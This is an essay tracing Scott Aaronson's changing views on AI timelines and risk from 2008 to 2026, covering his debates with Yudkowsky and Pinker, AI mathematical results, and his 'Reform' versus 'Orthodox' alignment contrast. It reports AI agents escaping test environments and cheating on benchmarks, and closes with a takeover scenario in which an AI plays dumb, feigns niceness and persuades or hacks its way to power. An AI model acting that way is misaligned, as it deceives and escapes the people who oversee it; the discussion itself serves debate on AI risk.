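# Scott Aaronson's changing views on AI risk

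## Who Aaronson is and why he thought superhuman AI was far away

Scott Aaronson is an American computer scientist who studies what quantum computers can and cannot do. He holds a chair at the University of Texas at Austin, directs its Quantum Information Center, and previously taught at MIT for nine years, according to the podcast host Steve Hsu in *Scott Aaronson*. His field, computational complexity theory, sorts problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Its most famous question, P versus NP, is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

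Aaronson has written about AI since the 2000s on his blog, Shtetl-Optimized, the main record of his views. Much of that record is in his replies to commenters, where he often argues more carefully than in the posts. In 2008 he thought it was too early to worry about an AI takeover. From 2022 to 2024 he worked on AI safety at OpenAI, and in September 2026 he wrote that the Singularity had begun.

The Singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and transforms civilisation very fast. The science fiction author Vernor Vinge set out the idea in a 1993 essay. Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* breaks Vinge's idea into three steps: people build computers at least as intelligent as humans, those computers rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent, and the world then changes beyond recognition. The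 inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea in his book *The Singularity Is Near*, which puts the event around 2045.

Kurzweil looked forward to it, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a largely self-taught AI theorist, feared that it would go badly unless someone first worked out how to build a "friendly" AI, one that would use its intelligence for human welfare. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which he helped to found in 2000, at first aimed to speed up the development of AI. It shifted its focus to the dangers of AI after he did, and later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2013 it moved from public outreach towards mathematical research, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky's readers became known as the rationalists. They gathered first at Overcoming Bias, a blog where he wrote alongside the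 economist Robin Hanson, and then at LessWrong, which he helped to found in early 2009, according to a biography at Play Podcasts. They were discussing AI takeover long before it was a mainstream concern, and Aaronson was reading them by about 2006.

His views passed through these stages:

- September 2008: Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, puts human-level AI centuries or millennia away.
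- August 2009: Aaronson, in *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, presents a video debate on the Singularity and quantum mechanics.
- May 2012: Aaronson answers a reader's question about psychopathic robots and stands by his 2008 opinions.
- October 2013: Aaronson, in *Three things that I should’ve gotten around to years ago*, defends LessWrong's ideas against personal attacks on the people who hold them.
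- 2022: Aaronson debates scaling, the practice of improving neural networks mainly by making them bigger, with the psychologist Steven Pinker.
- 2022 to 2024: he works on AI safety at OpenAI.
- November 2022: the mathematician Olle Häggström (2022), in *Scott Aaronson on AI safety*, rates an Aaronson lecture above any of his own on the subject.
- July 2023: Aaronson (2023), in *Archive for July, 2023*, posts a podcast debate with Yudkowsky and the AI critic Gary Marcus.
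- September 2026: he writes that the Singularity has begun.

### The case for "far"

Aaronson wrote *The Singularity Is Far* a week after reading Kurzweil's book, and he started with what he accepted. He thought that whatever suffering does for the soul doesn't justify it, and he would hesitate for only about five seconds before pressing a button that would rid the world of loneliness, disease and death. He saw nothing wrong with overcoming nature through technology. If machines demanded rights with originality, humour and wit, he thought people would have to grant them, even if the machines then made people obsolete. He also thought the whole scenario was compatible with the known laws of physics, but he disagreed with Kurzweil about when it would happen.

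Aaronson even defended the word "singularity." John Armstrong, a commenter, complained that an exponential curve takes forever to reach infinity, so Kurzweil's curves could never produce a singularity. Aaronson replied that a literal singularity does follow if growth comes in exponential bursts and the bursts get exponentially shorter. If the first burst lasts T years and each later one lasts half as long as the one before, infinitely many bursts fit into T + T/2 + T/4 + … = 2T years.

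Kurzweil knew that every exponential flattens eventually, but he was confident that current trends would continue until they hit physical limits. Aaronson rejected that confidence, because he saw "a few fragile and improbable victories" against a background of malice, stupidity and greed. His view reflected temperament more than evidence, and he admitted that emotion influenced it as much as it influenced Kurzweil's.

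Aaronson gave his evidence later, in the comments, where he predicted much less technological change in the 21st century than in the 20th. He argued that daily life in America had changed more between 1900 and 1950 than between 1950 and 2000, that transport, construction, power generation and medicine had improved "depressingly little" since mid-century, and that human spaceflight had retreated after the moon landings. He also argued that Moore's Law, the steady growth in computing power per chip, had essentially ended if one measured the speed of a single processor core, and that spreading work over many cores brings diminishing returns on many problems. Michael Vassar, a persistent critic in the thread, answered that life expectancy and the world economy had grown faster in the later period, though he called Aaronson's position intellectually defensible. It was defensible, but stagnation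 in transport is weak evidence about AI, and AI is not one of the problems that parallel processors handle badly.

Aaronson gave five reasons for not spending his life on the Singularity. The one he called most important came from complexity theory, where researchers get used to stating a problem exactly and knowing what would count as a solution, but having no idea how to find one. So they learn to ask which easier question somebody has to answer first. When asked when the original problem will be solved, they hedge, because even the best of them cannot tell how far away the solution is. This is good advice about what to work on, but it counts against confident predictions that the Singularity is far away as much as those that it is near.

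He also argued that a goal far enough in the future may turn out to be the wrong one. He could not name the discovery that would make uploading brains to computers look silly, but he asked whether anyone before 1950 had written a forecast of the 21st century that didn't now seem quaint. He added that most people had less need to worry about the Singularity because some clever people already did, just as others worried about asteroids.

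The Doomsday Argument was the strangest of the five. It treats you as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If humanity were going to flourish for billions of years, being born this early would be very unlikely, so your early position is some evidence that the future is short. Aaronson imagined civilisations that grow exponentially until they exhaust their planets and die. In a population that doubles every generation, the last generation contains more than half of all the people who ever lived, so most people live close to the end. After reading the rebuttals and the replies to them, he kept only "a certain check on futurian optimism". It is hard to see how even that supports a distant Singularity, since an early catastrophe caused by AI would also fit the argument.

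His last reason was his own experience. At 12 he tried to write a program that would pass the Turing Test and obey Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, but he couldn't write the subroutine that was supposed to understand the question. He programmed football-playing robots at Cornell, and at Berkeley he started in machine learning before switching to quantum computing. These experiences left him with the impression that AI was an exciting field but had some way to go before it could reproduce the results of a billion years of evolution. He reluctantly guessed that reaching human-level AI would be "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", and he was not convinced that the Singularity would come before 2045, or even before 2300.

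Vassar said he could think of only a few human goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia. Aaronson responded by restoring a phrase he had cut from his draft, about "the obvious potential for black swans along the way". He explained that his estimate assumed no surprise would change the terms of the question, an assumption he thought far from safe. Because he expected surprises, this condition leaves little of his forecast. Surveys of AI researchers a few years later gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*.

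In the meantime, Aaronson saw war, poverty, disease and climate change to deal with, and Democrats to elect. He wrote that a reasonable first step before anyone uploads a brain might be to bring the Enlightenment to the 98% of the world that had missed it. James Miller, another commenter, objected that this could be harder than building the AI. Aaronson replied that he did not mean it as a prerequisite, but that a more enlightened public would be more likely to use new technology for sane ends.

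### A million little keys

Yudkowsky was among the first to reply. He objected that Aaronson had mistaken ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it would take a long time, though he did not claim that AI was near. He wrote that flight and atomic energy still looked fifty years away or impossible when they were five years away.

Aaronson said he had offered only a probabilistic guess. He also disputed the history, saying that physicists in the 1930s had quickly understood that a bomb was feasible if a whole country turned itself into a uranium factory, but hadn't known that a country would. Vassar, who had just read a biography of Leo Szilard, countered that as late as 1939 most physicists thought a chain reaction impossible. Aaronson suspected that the deeper disagreement was over Yudkowsky's phrase "AI's key". He saw AI as a problem like cancer or climate change, with a million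 little keys that open doors onto more little keys.

William Newman gave the sharpest answer to this. He accepted that AI needed more than one insight, but guessed from the number of genes that lay out a baby's brain that a machine able to learn as a baby does would be no more complicated to design than the Unix operating system. Such designs had usually arrived within about a decade of affordable hardware. He expected the hardware within ten years and allowed ten more for the design, which comes to roughly 2028.

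Aaronson repeated in 2012 that AI had no single key, and that if it did, nobody would find it soon. When a commenter protested that Yudkowsky didn't believe in one either, Aaronson pointed to the 2008 exchange. He added that founders of the field such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had hoped for a few deep insights, and so had scorned statistical methods that rely on enormous computing power and huge bodies of text such as the web. Every year, he thought, the evidence grew that the people looking for a key were "on the wrong side of history". He was right about that, but it gave him no reason to expect a long wait. If progress comes from computing power and data, it can go as fast as people are willing to pay for them, and it may solve a million small problems at once.

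### Hanson's reply and the "kitchen sink"

Robin Hanson (2008), in *Aaronson on Singularity*, conceded nearly all of Aaronson's points. He agreed that hand-coded AI looked hard and far off, that AIs would be comprehensible, and that their arrival might not end poverty or despotism. He also granted that most economists expected steady, modest growth, and that one might well prefer to finish the Enlightenment before AIs arrived. But he said that nobody gets to choose the order of events, and that the point was to avoid being blindsided.

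His own concern was whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. He thought this likely within about half a century. Emulation might get around Aaronson's main reason for expecting delay, because an engineer could copy a brain without first understanding how intelligence works. Aaronson gave a partial answer in his own comment thread, where he argued against one route to emulation. Many hopes for scanning and uploading brains rested on tiny machines working inside the body. Aaronson cited the physicist Richard Jones, who argued that anyone building such machines would have to reinvent molecular biology and so catch up with three billion years of evolution.

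Hanson's readers were harsher. One said that Aaronson had given "no justification whatsoever" for his timescales of centuries and millennia, and called the post emotionally motivated pessimism. Another found the reasoning "suspiciously kitchen sink," saying that Aaronson seemed to start from a wish that the Singularity not come yet and then add every unrelated reason to think it wouldn't.

This is partly right. The sea of blood and tears conveys a mood, as does most of what survives of the Doomsday Argument. The appeals to easier questions and to the division of labour are real arguments, but they concern how Aaronson should spend his time, and they would be about as strong if AI were eighty years away instead of eight hundred. Only the slowdown in technology and his impression of AI research bear on the date, so the number that readers remembered had the least support.

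### Faster, or different in kind?

Aaronson also objected to the idea that future AIs would be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, can do things that a finite automaton, a machine with a small fixed memory, cannot. But no machine is that far above a Turing machine, because above a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, and they differ only in speed. If humans are above that threshold, he argued, we could follow what a superintelligence does by playing it "in extreme slow motion".

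In 2012 Aaronson turned this into a conjecture that for every AI that can physically exist, there is some constant k such that a reasonably intelligent human could understand the AI perfectly if someone slowed it down by a factor of k. His first premise was the Church–Turing thesis, which he took to imply that any universal machine can simulate any other. His second was that a careful person, such as anyone who could get a B- in his undergraduate course, can learn to execute a program step by step with pencil and paper. He allowed that k might be 10<sup>20</sup>. A human would then need about three trillion years, or 230 times the age of the universe, to follow one second of the AI's thinking.

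In the 2008 thread, Anna Salamon questioned whether simulating a thing amounts to understanding it. She suggested that mice, with the right conditioning and some way of recording states, could probably carry out the steps of a universal computer too, so universality could not be what puts humans in a class with superintelligences and leaves mice out. Aaronson replied that he wasn't sure anyone could even teach a rat the XOR function (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). He said humans were different because one could feed them an arbitrary program. He granted that the analogy between intelligence and computational power was "not all that strong".

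A commenter on LessWrong later made the same point, writing that if Aaronson's argument works, then a well-trained, fast, immortal dog could understand integrals, because it could simulate Mathematica, a program that does calculus. The commenter left open whether Aaronson meant to claim that much, but he did. In the 2012 thread, he had written that the human could work out what the AI was doing, and why, by tracing every step of its execution.

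Lou Scheffer had the best reply to that. Many people can follow a standard routine for decomposing a matrix line by line, but far fewer can explain why it works. Physicists believe that high-temperature superconductors obey ordinary quantum mechanics, which a patient person could simulate, yet thousands of physicists had not explained how these materials work after decades of effort. I see no good answer to these cases. Universality shows that a human with enough paper and time could reproduce an AI's outputs, but Aaronson needed to show that the human could also understand them.

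Even if the conjecture is true, it offers little comfort, because, as Newman pointed out in 2008, machines only ten or a hundred times better than people at designing AI would make the world very strange. When Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong reader, asked Aaronson in 2012 whether complexity theory might limit an AI that improved itself, Aaronson said he couldn't see how. Simple programs can rewrite themselves, copy themselves and run programs far more complicated than they are. The only limits he knew of came from physics, at around 10<sup>43</sup> operations per second, and an AI would leave humans "in the dust" long before reaching them.

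### The dialogue with Yudkowsky

He had expressed much the same view in August 2009, when he debated Yudkowsky on the video site Bloggingheads.tv. Aaronson knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI. But he said his uncertainty was in the exponent, meaning that he could not tell whether it would take tens, hundreds or thousands of years, and thousands seemed quite possible. This states his position better than the answer he said he would give at gunpoint, because a person unsure of the exponent has to allow some chance that it is small.

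Aaronson apologised afterwards in case he and Yudkowsky had agreed too much. One reader could not believe his estimate of a thousand years, given how far computers had come in the previous twenty, and told him to just say so if he couldn't guess. Another thought that even thousands of years might be too short, since an AI would still have to test its ideas through slow experiments in the real world. On LessWrong, one reader thought Aaronson had been defending a losing position. Another thought he had made a valid objection to Yudkowsky's picture of a few people in a basement solving friendly AI, since science doesn't usually advance that way.

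Several commenters criticized Yudkowsky personally, and one called the whole subject pointless. Aaronson disagreed. He wrote that being "really, really obsessed" with the Singularity was sensible for anyone who believed that it was near and that present actions had a real chance of shaping it. He was not confident in either belief himself.

This explains the advice Aaronson gave in the May 2012 discussion, when Kruel asked whether to donate to SIAI. Aaronson told him to donate if, and only if, he wanted to support what the institute tangibly did, chiefly its Singularity Summit conference and Yudkowsky's essays on rationality. He thought the uncertainties about friendly AI were so great that nobody could say whether research on it would raise or lower the chance of catastrophe. A commenter on LessWrong, where a thread quoted the reply, found this a strange assumption to start from and asked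 whether Aaronson also thought that work on P versus NP was as likely to reduce our understanding of it as to increase it.

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, asked him whether the advice depended on AI being centuries away. Aaronson said it did, and that if he gave any significant weight to AI arriving within a few decades, his views about the most pressing tasks would almost certainly be different.

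## How AI progress changed his forecasts

In *On being wrong about AI*, a post from December 2023, Aaronson recalled an idea he had in 2014 for building a far better chatbot than Eugene Goostman, a program whose promoters said it had passed the Turing Test. He thought it should already be possible to do this by training a chatbot on all the text on the Internet. He assumed the experts had a good reason for not trying it, and he dropped the idea without making a forecast from it. OpenAI's GPT models later worked in much the same way.

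In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) describes AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players from 2016, as the "first rumblings", but it did not change his forecasts at the time. He changed his mind during the pandemic, when GPT-3 and the evidence for scaling persuaded him that a revolution in generative AI was about to happen, and he went on to take the job at OpenAI. Readers of his blog and others ridiculed him for it, saying that GPT-3 was a stochastic parrot, a program that only recombines text statistically, and no different from ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' statements back into questions.

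### The debate with Steven Pinker

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), posted in June 2022, contains an essay by Pinker, Aaronson's response, and Pinker's reply. The debate grew out of a dispute between the blogger Scott Alexander, who expected each larger model to avoid the blunders of the last, and Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who kept finding new ones.

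Pinker first asked whether people think the way GPT-3 does. He thought not, because GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children need about three years. He then asked whether bigger models would lead to artificial general intelligence, a question he considered confused. He defined intelligence as using information to reach a goal in some environment, so there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expected engineers to build "better and better gadgets" but never an all-purpose superintelligence. He added that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show that it could fake one. Eighteen months later, a reader of Aaronson's blog joked about how badly legal citations invented by chatbots fared in court.

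Aaronson admitted that he couldn't define general intelligence, so he offered an example: an AI that says whatever Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. If there were also sped-up versions of John von Neumann and Jane Austen, the original humans would have little left to do except understand the AIs' ideas and carry them out. If the brain is a kind of computer, such an AI is possible in principle, and whether anyone can build it is an engineering question. This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is a meaningless idea, but Aaronson said that one could accept all of it and still think superintelligence was millennia away.

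Pinker objected that a thousandfold speed-up makes little difference when the space of possible theories grows exponentially. Aaronson called this a switcheroo, because the simulated Einstein already has Einstein's gift for finding shortcuts through that space before anyone speeds him up. Pinker's better objection was that particle accelerators and clinical trials don't run faster when scientists think faster, so thinking a thousand times faster will not make science a thousand times faster. Pure mathematics needs no experiments, which may be part of why AI advanced so far there first.

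Aaronson's own, cautious forecast was that by the end of the decade people would know vastly more about whether larger models could reject absurd premises or produce original proofs. He thought the two sides sounded so far apart because they were in different modes. In "February 2020 mode", named for the last weeks before COVID shut down much of the world, serious people look for the flaw in an extrapolation because its conclusion seems absurd. In "March 2020 mode", they realise the extrapolation was right and ask why they didn't start preparing earlier. He conceded that the first mode is often wiser for outsiders, as it was with the Y2K bug, and placed himself at around February 26. He and Pinker resumed the argument that July in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022).

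### "On being wrong about AI"

In December 2023, some rationalists on Twitter shared the 2009 dialogue in which Aaronson told Yudkowsky that superhuman AI could plausibly take thousands of years. Aaronson replied that he had been wrong and thought about the mistake every day. He then gave some possible defences and asked his readers whether they had foreseen the AI boom.

Aaronson pointed out that Yudkowsky, who had seemed to expect one key idea to produce AI, hadn't foreseen the form the boom took either. But Yudkowsky had been wrong about the method, while Aaronson had been wrong about the date. Liron, who was among those who had shared the clip, said he too had expected a cleaner breakthrough than scaling, but had thought breakthroughs would keep coming until one was enough, probably within a few decades.

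Aaronson also said that hardly anyone, including most experts, had predicted what neural networks did after about 2012. Several comments in the thread support this. Misha Belkin, who works on the theory of machine learning, wrote that the theory of 2010 made such progress look impossible with any method in the foreseeable future, and that radically new methods could have taken 100 or even 1,000 years. In 2010, 2016 and 2019, Davis had not foreseen the boom, and he recalled that around 1988 he had predicted nothing like YouTube would ever exist. William Gasarch, a complexity theorist, thought anybody who claimed to have known in 2010 was lying to themselves or had a selective memory. That may be too harsh, since one reader had bet a friend in about 2010 that strong AI would arrive by 2046.

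Aaronson foresaw AI progress no worse than his colleagues did, but that doesn't make his guess of "thousands of years" reasonable. Belkin concluded that researchers had greatly overestimated both their theory and the complexity of human intelligence, and each mistake would make AI look further away than it was.

Aaronson's weakest defence is his claim that he still knew of no principle by which he should have predicted the boom. He granted that Kurzweil had more or less predicted it, but thought Kurzweil's dates too absurdly precise to come from any sound method. When a commenter named Pete asked whether extending Kurzweil's curves wasn't a principle, Aaronson replied that it was at most a heuristic that had worked in this case and failed in others. But forecasters seldom have anything better than heuristics, which should be judged by their records. Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard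 AI textbook, judged Kurzweil's forecasts this way. He thought some of them wildly optimistic, but Kurzweil's past predictions had turned out better than Norvig's own, and over time Norvig leaned towards Kurzweil. Aaronson had also seen a forecast of this kind in his own blog's comments in 2008, when William Newman used the price of hardware to estimate a date of roughly 2028.

It also counts in Aaronson's favour that he changed his mind quickly once he saw the evidence, and didn't invent reasons why his earlier scepticism had been right all along. He did so while it was still unclear where things were heading, since many of his colleagues expected language models to plateau when they ran out of Internet text to train on. The physicist Mark Srednicki went further, saying that the 2009 position was still correct. He would be impressed when an AI found the "elementary" proof of the prime number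 theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out, and he noted that ChatGPT couldn't yet multiply. Aaronson called this a beautiful example of moving the goalposts, since only a handful of humans had ever been capable of finding that proof. Less than three years later, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how closely the primes follow that theorem.

### The burden of proof

Aaronson came to see that he had not been as radically uncertain in 2009 as he had believed. He had demanded proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, not from those who predicted that things would go on as before. He thought most of the world made the same mistake about COVID in early 2020. He resolved never to use "radical ignorance as an excuse" for guessing that everything will stay basically the same.

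A reader, Alex K, objected that any particular thing is still much more likely to stay the same than to change radically. That is true of any one year, but even a 2% chance of human-level AI arriving each year would mean a 64% chance within fifty years and an 87% chance within a hundred. Muga Sofer, who had liked some of the mocking tweets, also argued that a thousand years of progress at anything like the current rate would be far more than AI needed.

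Later in the thread, Aaronson offered a second explanation, which he came to prefer. He felt that in 2009 he had to either accept that a self-taught genius in a basement would soon use secret insights to summon a world-destroying god, or reject the whole way of thinking that led there. He was confident that even in 1999, if asked, he would have found it plausible that a neural network with hundreds of billions of parameters, trained on the whole Internet, might show an impressive grasp of language. Perhaps he would have, but in 2008 he had already been offered two alternatives that didn't need a genius in a basement, Newman's learning machine and Hanson's brain emulation.

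Aaronson told one commenter that he still had plenty of uncertainty "in the exponent", and that his real failure was not taking seriously the chance that the exponent was small.

### From a lemma to the Millennium Problems

In the same thread, Aaronson wrote that no language model had yet produced what he would call an original mathematical insight, but that AlphaGo was a reminder that this could change with little warning. He thought progress might come from combining a language model with a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies every step of an argument by computer, and with AlphaGo's technique of using search to turn a weak player into a stronger one and then learning from the stronger one.

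In September 2025, Aaronson reported in *The QMA Singularity* his first paper in which a key technical step came from AI. QMA is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a quantum computer can check a "yes" answer using a quantum state it is sent. The check may reject a correct answer, and two researchers had recently shown how to make the chance of this doubly exponentially small. Aaronson and one of the two, Freek Witteveen, proved that no method can do better if it treats the checking procedure as a black box.

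The proof required showing that the largest eigenvalue of a certain changing matrix could not start near 0 and then stay extremely close to 1. Aaronson asked OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking for help. Its first answer was wrong, and he explained why. After half an hour of such exchanges, it suggested adding up 1/(1 − λ) over all the eigenvalues λ. This sum becomes very large when any eigenvalue comes close to 1, and it is much easier to control than the largest eigenvalue because it is a ratio of polynomials of limited degree.

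One commenter thought the formula "really obvious". Others identified it as a standard tool in the study of random matrices, and as a function earlier researchers had used for almost exactly this purpose. Phillip Harris suggested a simpler function and became a co-author of the later version of the paper, Aaronson, Harris and Witteveen's *Limits to black-box amplification in QMA* (2025). Aaronson agreed that the step should have been obvious to him and Witteveen. But he argued that an AI already speeds up discovery if it supplies steps researchers should have seen themselves, and he was sure thousands of such cases would follow. He still thought the AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole paper that was correct and good.

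That limit did not last long. In May 2026 Aaronson wrote about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős, who posed the problem, conjectured in 1946 that the maximum number grows barely faster than n. An internal OpenAI model refuted this with a construction that gives about n<sup>1+ε</sup> pairs, where ε is only around 10<sup>−38</sup>. Any fixed ε above zero is enough to refute the conjecture, and the mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014. Aaronson cautioned that the public wasn't hearing about the hundreds of problems the model had failed to solve, and that it might be finding results humans had missed because they were trying to prove Erdős right. He still concluded that mathematics had gone "over the top of this particular rollercoaster".

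Some of his commenters said that the model had only churned out garbage for humans to sift. Others said that Erdős's problems had never been serious mathematics, unlike the grand theories of algebraic geometry. Aaronson passed this on to a leading algebraic geometer, who laughed and said that people tell themselves whatever they need to cope. Aaronson himself replied that anyone judging AI should compare it with the AI of four years earlier and expect progress to continue at least at the same rate. He added that anyone who expected progress to reach a limit should say where and why.

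He also told them about an X user who had posted a real Monet, said it was made by AI, and asked what made it worse than a genuine one. Art lovers explained at length that it was flat and lifeless, then learned that it was real. The example shows how easily people find the faults they expect, but not that any particular AI story or proof is good.

### "No backsies"

Aaronson began *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (15 September 2026) with what he and other sceptics used to say twenty years earlier. They thought it wildly implausible that a self-improving superintelligence would burst out of a hacker's basement without warning. They said there would be signs first, and that the time to panic would be when those signs appeared. AI agents would break out of containment and conspire to hack websites in pursuit of strange goals, and AI would solve major mathematical problems, even the Clay Millennium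 Problems, which carry million-dollar prizes.

He now said that the signs had appeared. AI systems had escaped from their test environments, and a week earlier OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay problems. The solution showed that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, even from a smooth start, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Researchers working with AI had also solved the question of perfect completeness for QMA, the larger problem behind his 2025 paper. So he expressed his position as a scream of more than a hundred capital A's, and described it as his sceptical position of 2006, honestly updated.

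Aaronson asked whether he would have agreed in 2006, if shown the past few weeks' news, that it looked like the start of the Singularity. He concluded that he would have, and he didn't let himself take that answer back ("No backsies"). He wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation in their lifetimes, and that "you and I" had been wrong. He argued that nobody had to trust an extrapolation any more, because the evidence was on the front page.

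By this argument, sceptics owe an explanation if they now reject a standard they chose before they knew how things would turn out. Sometimes they have a good one, because a machine can pass a test without having what the test was supposed to detect. As a commenter pointed out in 2023, researchers once thought that strong chess would require strategy and understanding, until faster search beat Garry Kasparov. But this explanation gets harder to believe when AI solves dozens of old problems in unrelated fields within a few weeks.

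However, the match with the old warning signs is looser than Aaronson made it sound. In August he had noted that the escaped agents were trying to cheat on benchmarks and had no strange goals of their own. The Singularity, as Vinge described it, also requires machines that rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves, which a proof about fluids can't show. In November Aaronson mentioned that many of the smartest people he knew expected this in 12 to 18 months, so it hadn't happened yet. He had good evidence that the alarm had gone off, but less evidence that the Singularity "has already started", even with his qualifications that it was "wildly unevenly distributed" and that he still unloaded the dishwasher.

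Four days later, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, reprinted much of the post without comment on the blog Marginal Revolution. His excerpt starts at the scream and includes the conclusion but leaves out its main premise, the list of warning signs.

### October and November 2026

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) called the day one of the biggest in the history of mathematics. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can even slightly improve on the best known approximations for a range of optimisation problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper almost unreadable without AI help and called its central construction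 "some alien craziness". Aaronson wrote that hardly any human yet understood any of the proofs, and that the race to understand them had only begun.

In early November a startup called Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture is roughly that if a simple formula with many yes-or-no inputs varies at all, then at least one input must have a noticeable effect on it. It follows that quantum computers have no enormous advantage in answering yes-or-no questions about random data. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, was satisfied to have been right and disappointed that humans hadn't proved it first. He thought they very likely would have, given some more years.

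At a dinner on 19 November, someone asked Aaronson whether AI was still several years from proving the Riemann hypothesis, and he answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. The next morning he saw the news that Levent Alpöge had proved it with Anthropic's models, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) bet that the proof would stand, because nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate. Many readers missed the joke in the title and scolded him for belittling language models.

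Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP. This means that no reasonably small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix, although such circuits can compute the closely related determinant. Complexity theorists had regarded proving this as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the 1970s. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) said that his confidence in P ≠ NP had dropped from 97% to 95% when the two companies refuted a stronger conjecture, and was now back to 96%.

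The next day OpenAI proved that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n<sup>9/4</sup> steps and no fewer. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that the true exponent was 2. He had always doubted it because he saw no strong argument on either side, though he had not been as even-handed about AI in 2009. He was shocked that AI could prove any lower bound on the exponent above 2, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) now felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. The week was much as he had always imagined the beginning of a singularity, and he hoped it would be one only for hard mathematics problems.

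By then he had no patience for people who denied that AI was solving these problems, and he compared them to flat-earthers. Other commenters questioned the value of the results. In 2023 a commenter named James Gallagher had told AI to solve a hard problem in physics or mathematics that people cared about. Under the post on VP ≠ VNP, a commenter of the same name remarked that such results had cost trillions of dollars and asked whether a long-lasting phone battery would be next. Another reader thought the Riemann hypothesis "cool" but wanted cures for diseases and a working fusion reactor. It is fair to ask what the proofs are good for, but the question becomes goalpost-moving when someone uses it to avoid admitting that AI has done what they said it couldn't.

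### How his forecasts turned out

Aaronson's forecasts were least accurate when he guessed at distant dates, and more accurate when he described how progress would happen or looked only a few years ahead. The successful forecasts were also vaguer, which made them harder to get wrong.

| When | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Human-level AI is many centuries or millennia away | Failed, as he admits |
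| 2008 and 2012 | AI has no single key | Held: progress came mainly from scaling |
| 2022 | By 2030 people will know far more about what scaled-up models can do, including original proofs | Held, within about four years |
| 2023 | AI mathematics will need proof checkers such as Lean | Largely held: many of the major 2026 proofs came with Lean certificates |
| September 2025 | Thousands of cases will follow in which AI supplies a missing step | The direction held, but AI soon went on to whole proofs |
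| November 2026 | A proof of P ≠ NP is not far off | Open |

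## How dangerous he thinks AI is

By 2022 Aaronson took it for granted that AI would change civilisation at least as much as the Internet had. Unlike Yudkowsky, he did not think it would probably kill everyone. He had come to accept that AI was progressing fast, but he moved towards Yudkowsky's view much more slowly.

### Orthodox and Reform

Critics often call AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, a religion with its own prophets and apocalypse. Aaronson, in *Reform AI Alignment*, answered in November 2022 that technology, unlike the objects of older religions, arrives whether or not anyone believes in it. If alignment was a religion, he added, it was now big enough to have branches, and he named two after branches of Judaism. Orthodox alignment was the school of Yudkowsky and MIRI. Reform alignment was his own, and he thought it included a large share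 of the safety researchers in universities and companies. He contrasted them on eight points:

| Question | Orthodox | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| What will decide humanity's fate? | A few elite engineers, over the next decade or two | AI along with war, climate and politics, which all affect one another |
| How much does public outreach matter? | Little, because most people can't understand the issue | Winning broad public support is close to a moral duty |
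| Which AI is the main worry? | One that deceives people while it works to destroy them | Equally, a powerful AI in the hands of bad people, which will come much earlier |
| Is research on existing systems useful? | Barely, because their dangers are trivial by comparison | Yes, it is one of the only ways to learn which safety ideas work |
| How fast will the danger arrive? | In hours or days, a scenario known as "FOOM" | Over decades, in plain sight, while nobody can line up the incentives to stop it |
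| Should someone take a drastic "pivotal act" to stop others from building dangerous AI? | Yes, perhaps by using a safe AI to run worldwide surveillance | Such an act might cause the very disaster it aims to prevent |
| Can mainstream science help? | It moves too slowly | Safety research needs its support |
| What can intelligence do by itself? | Take whatever it needs, for example by tricking a laboratory into making nanobots | Less, because an AI would also need power, access to the physical world and probably human allies |

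Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped to write the AI 2027 scenario, replied to every point. He thought the first half of the list was roughly fair and the second half was a misrepresentation. He wrote that the Orthodox also feared a pivotal act would backfire, and that they would love mainstream science to join them if it could move fast enough. He agreed that an AI would need electricity and human help, but thought it might get both quite easily by playing dumb, pretending to be nice and then persuading or hacking its way to them. Aaronson thought most of this was quibbling. He remembered Yudkowsky writing about takeovers that lasted hours or days, and he expected enormous bottlenecks between an AI emailing a laboratory and an army of nanobots existing.

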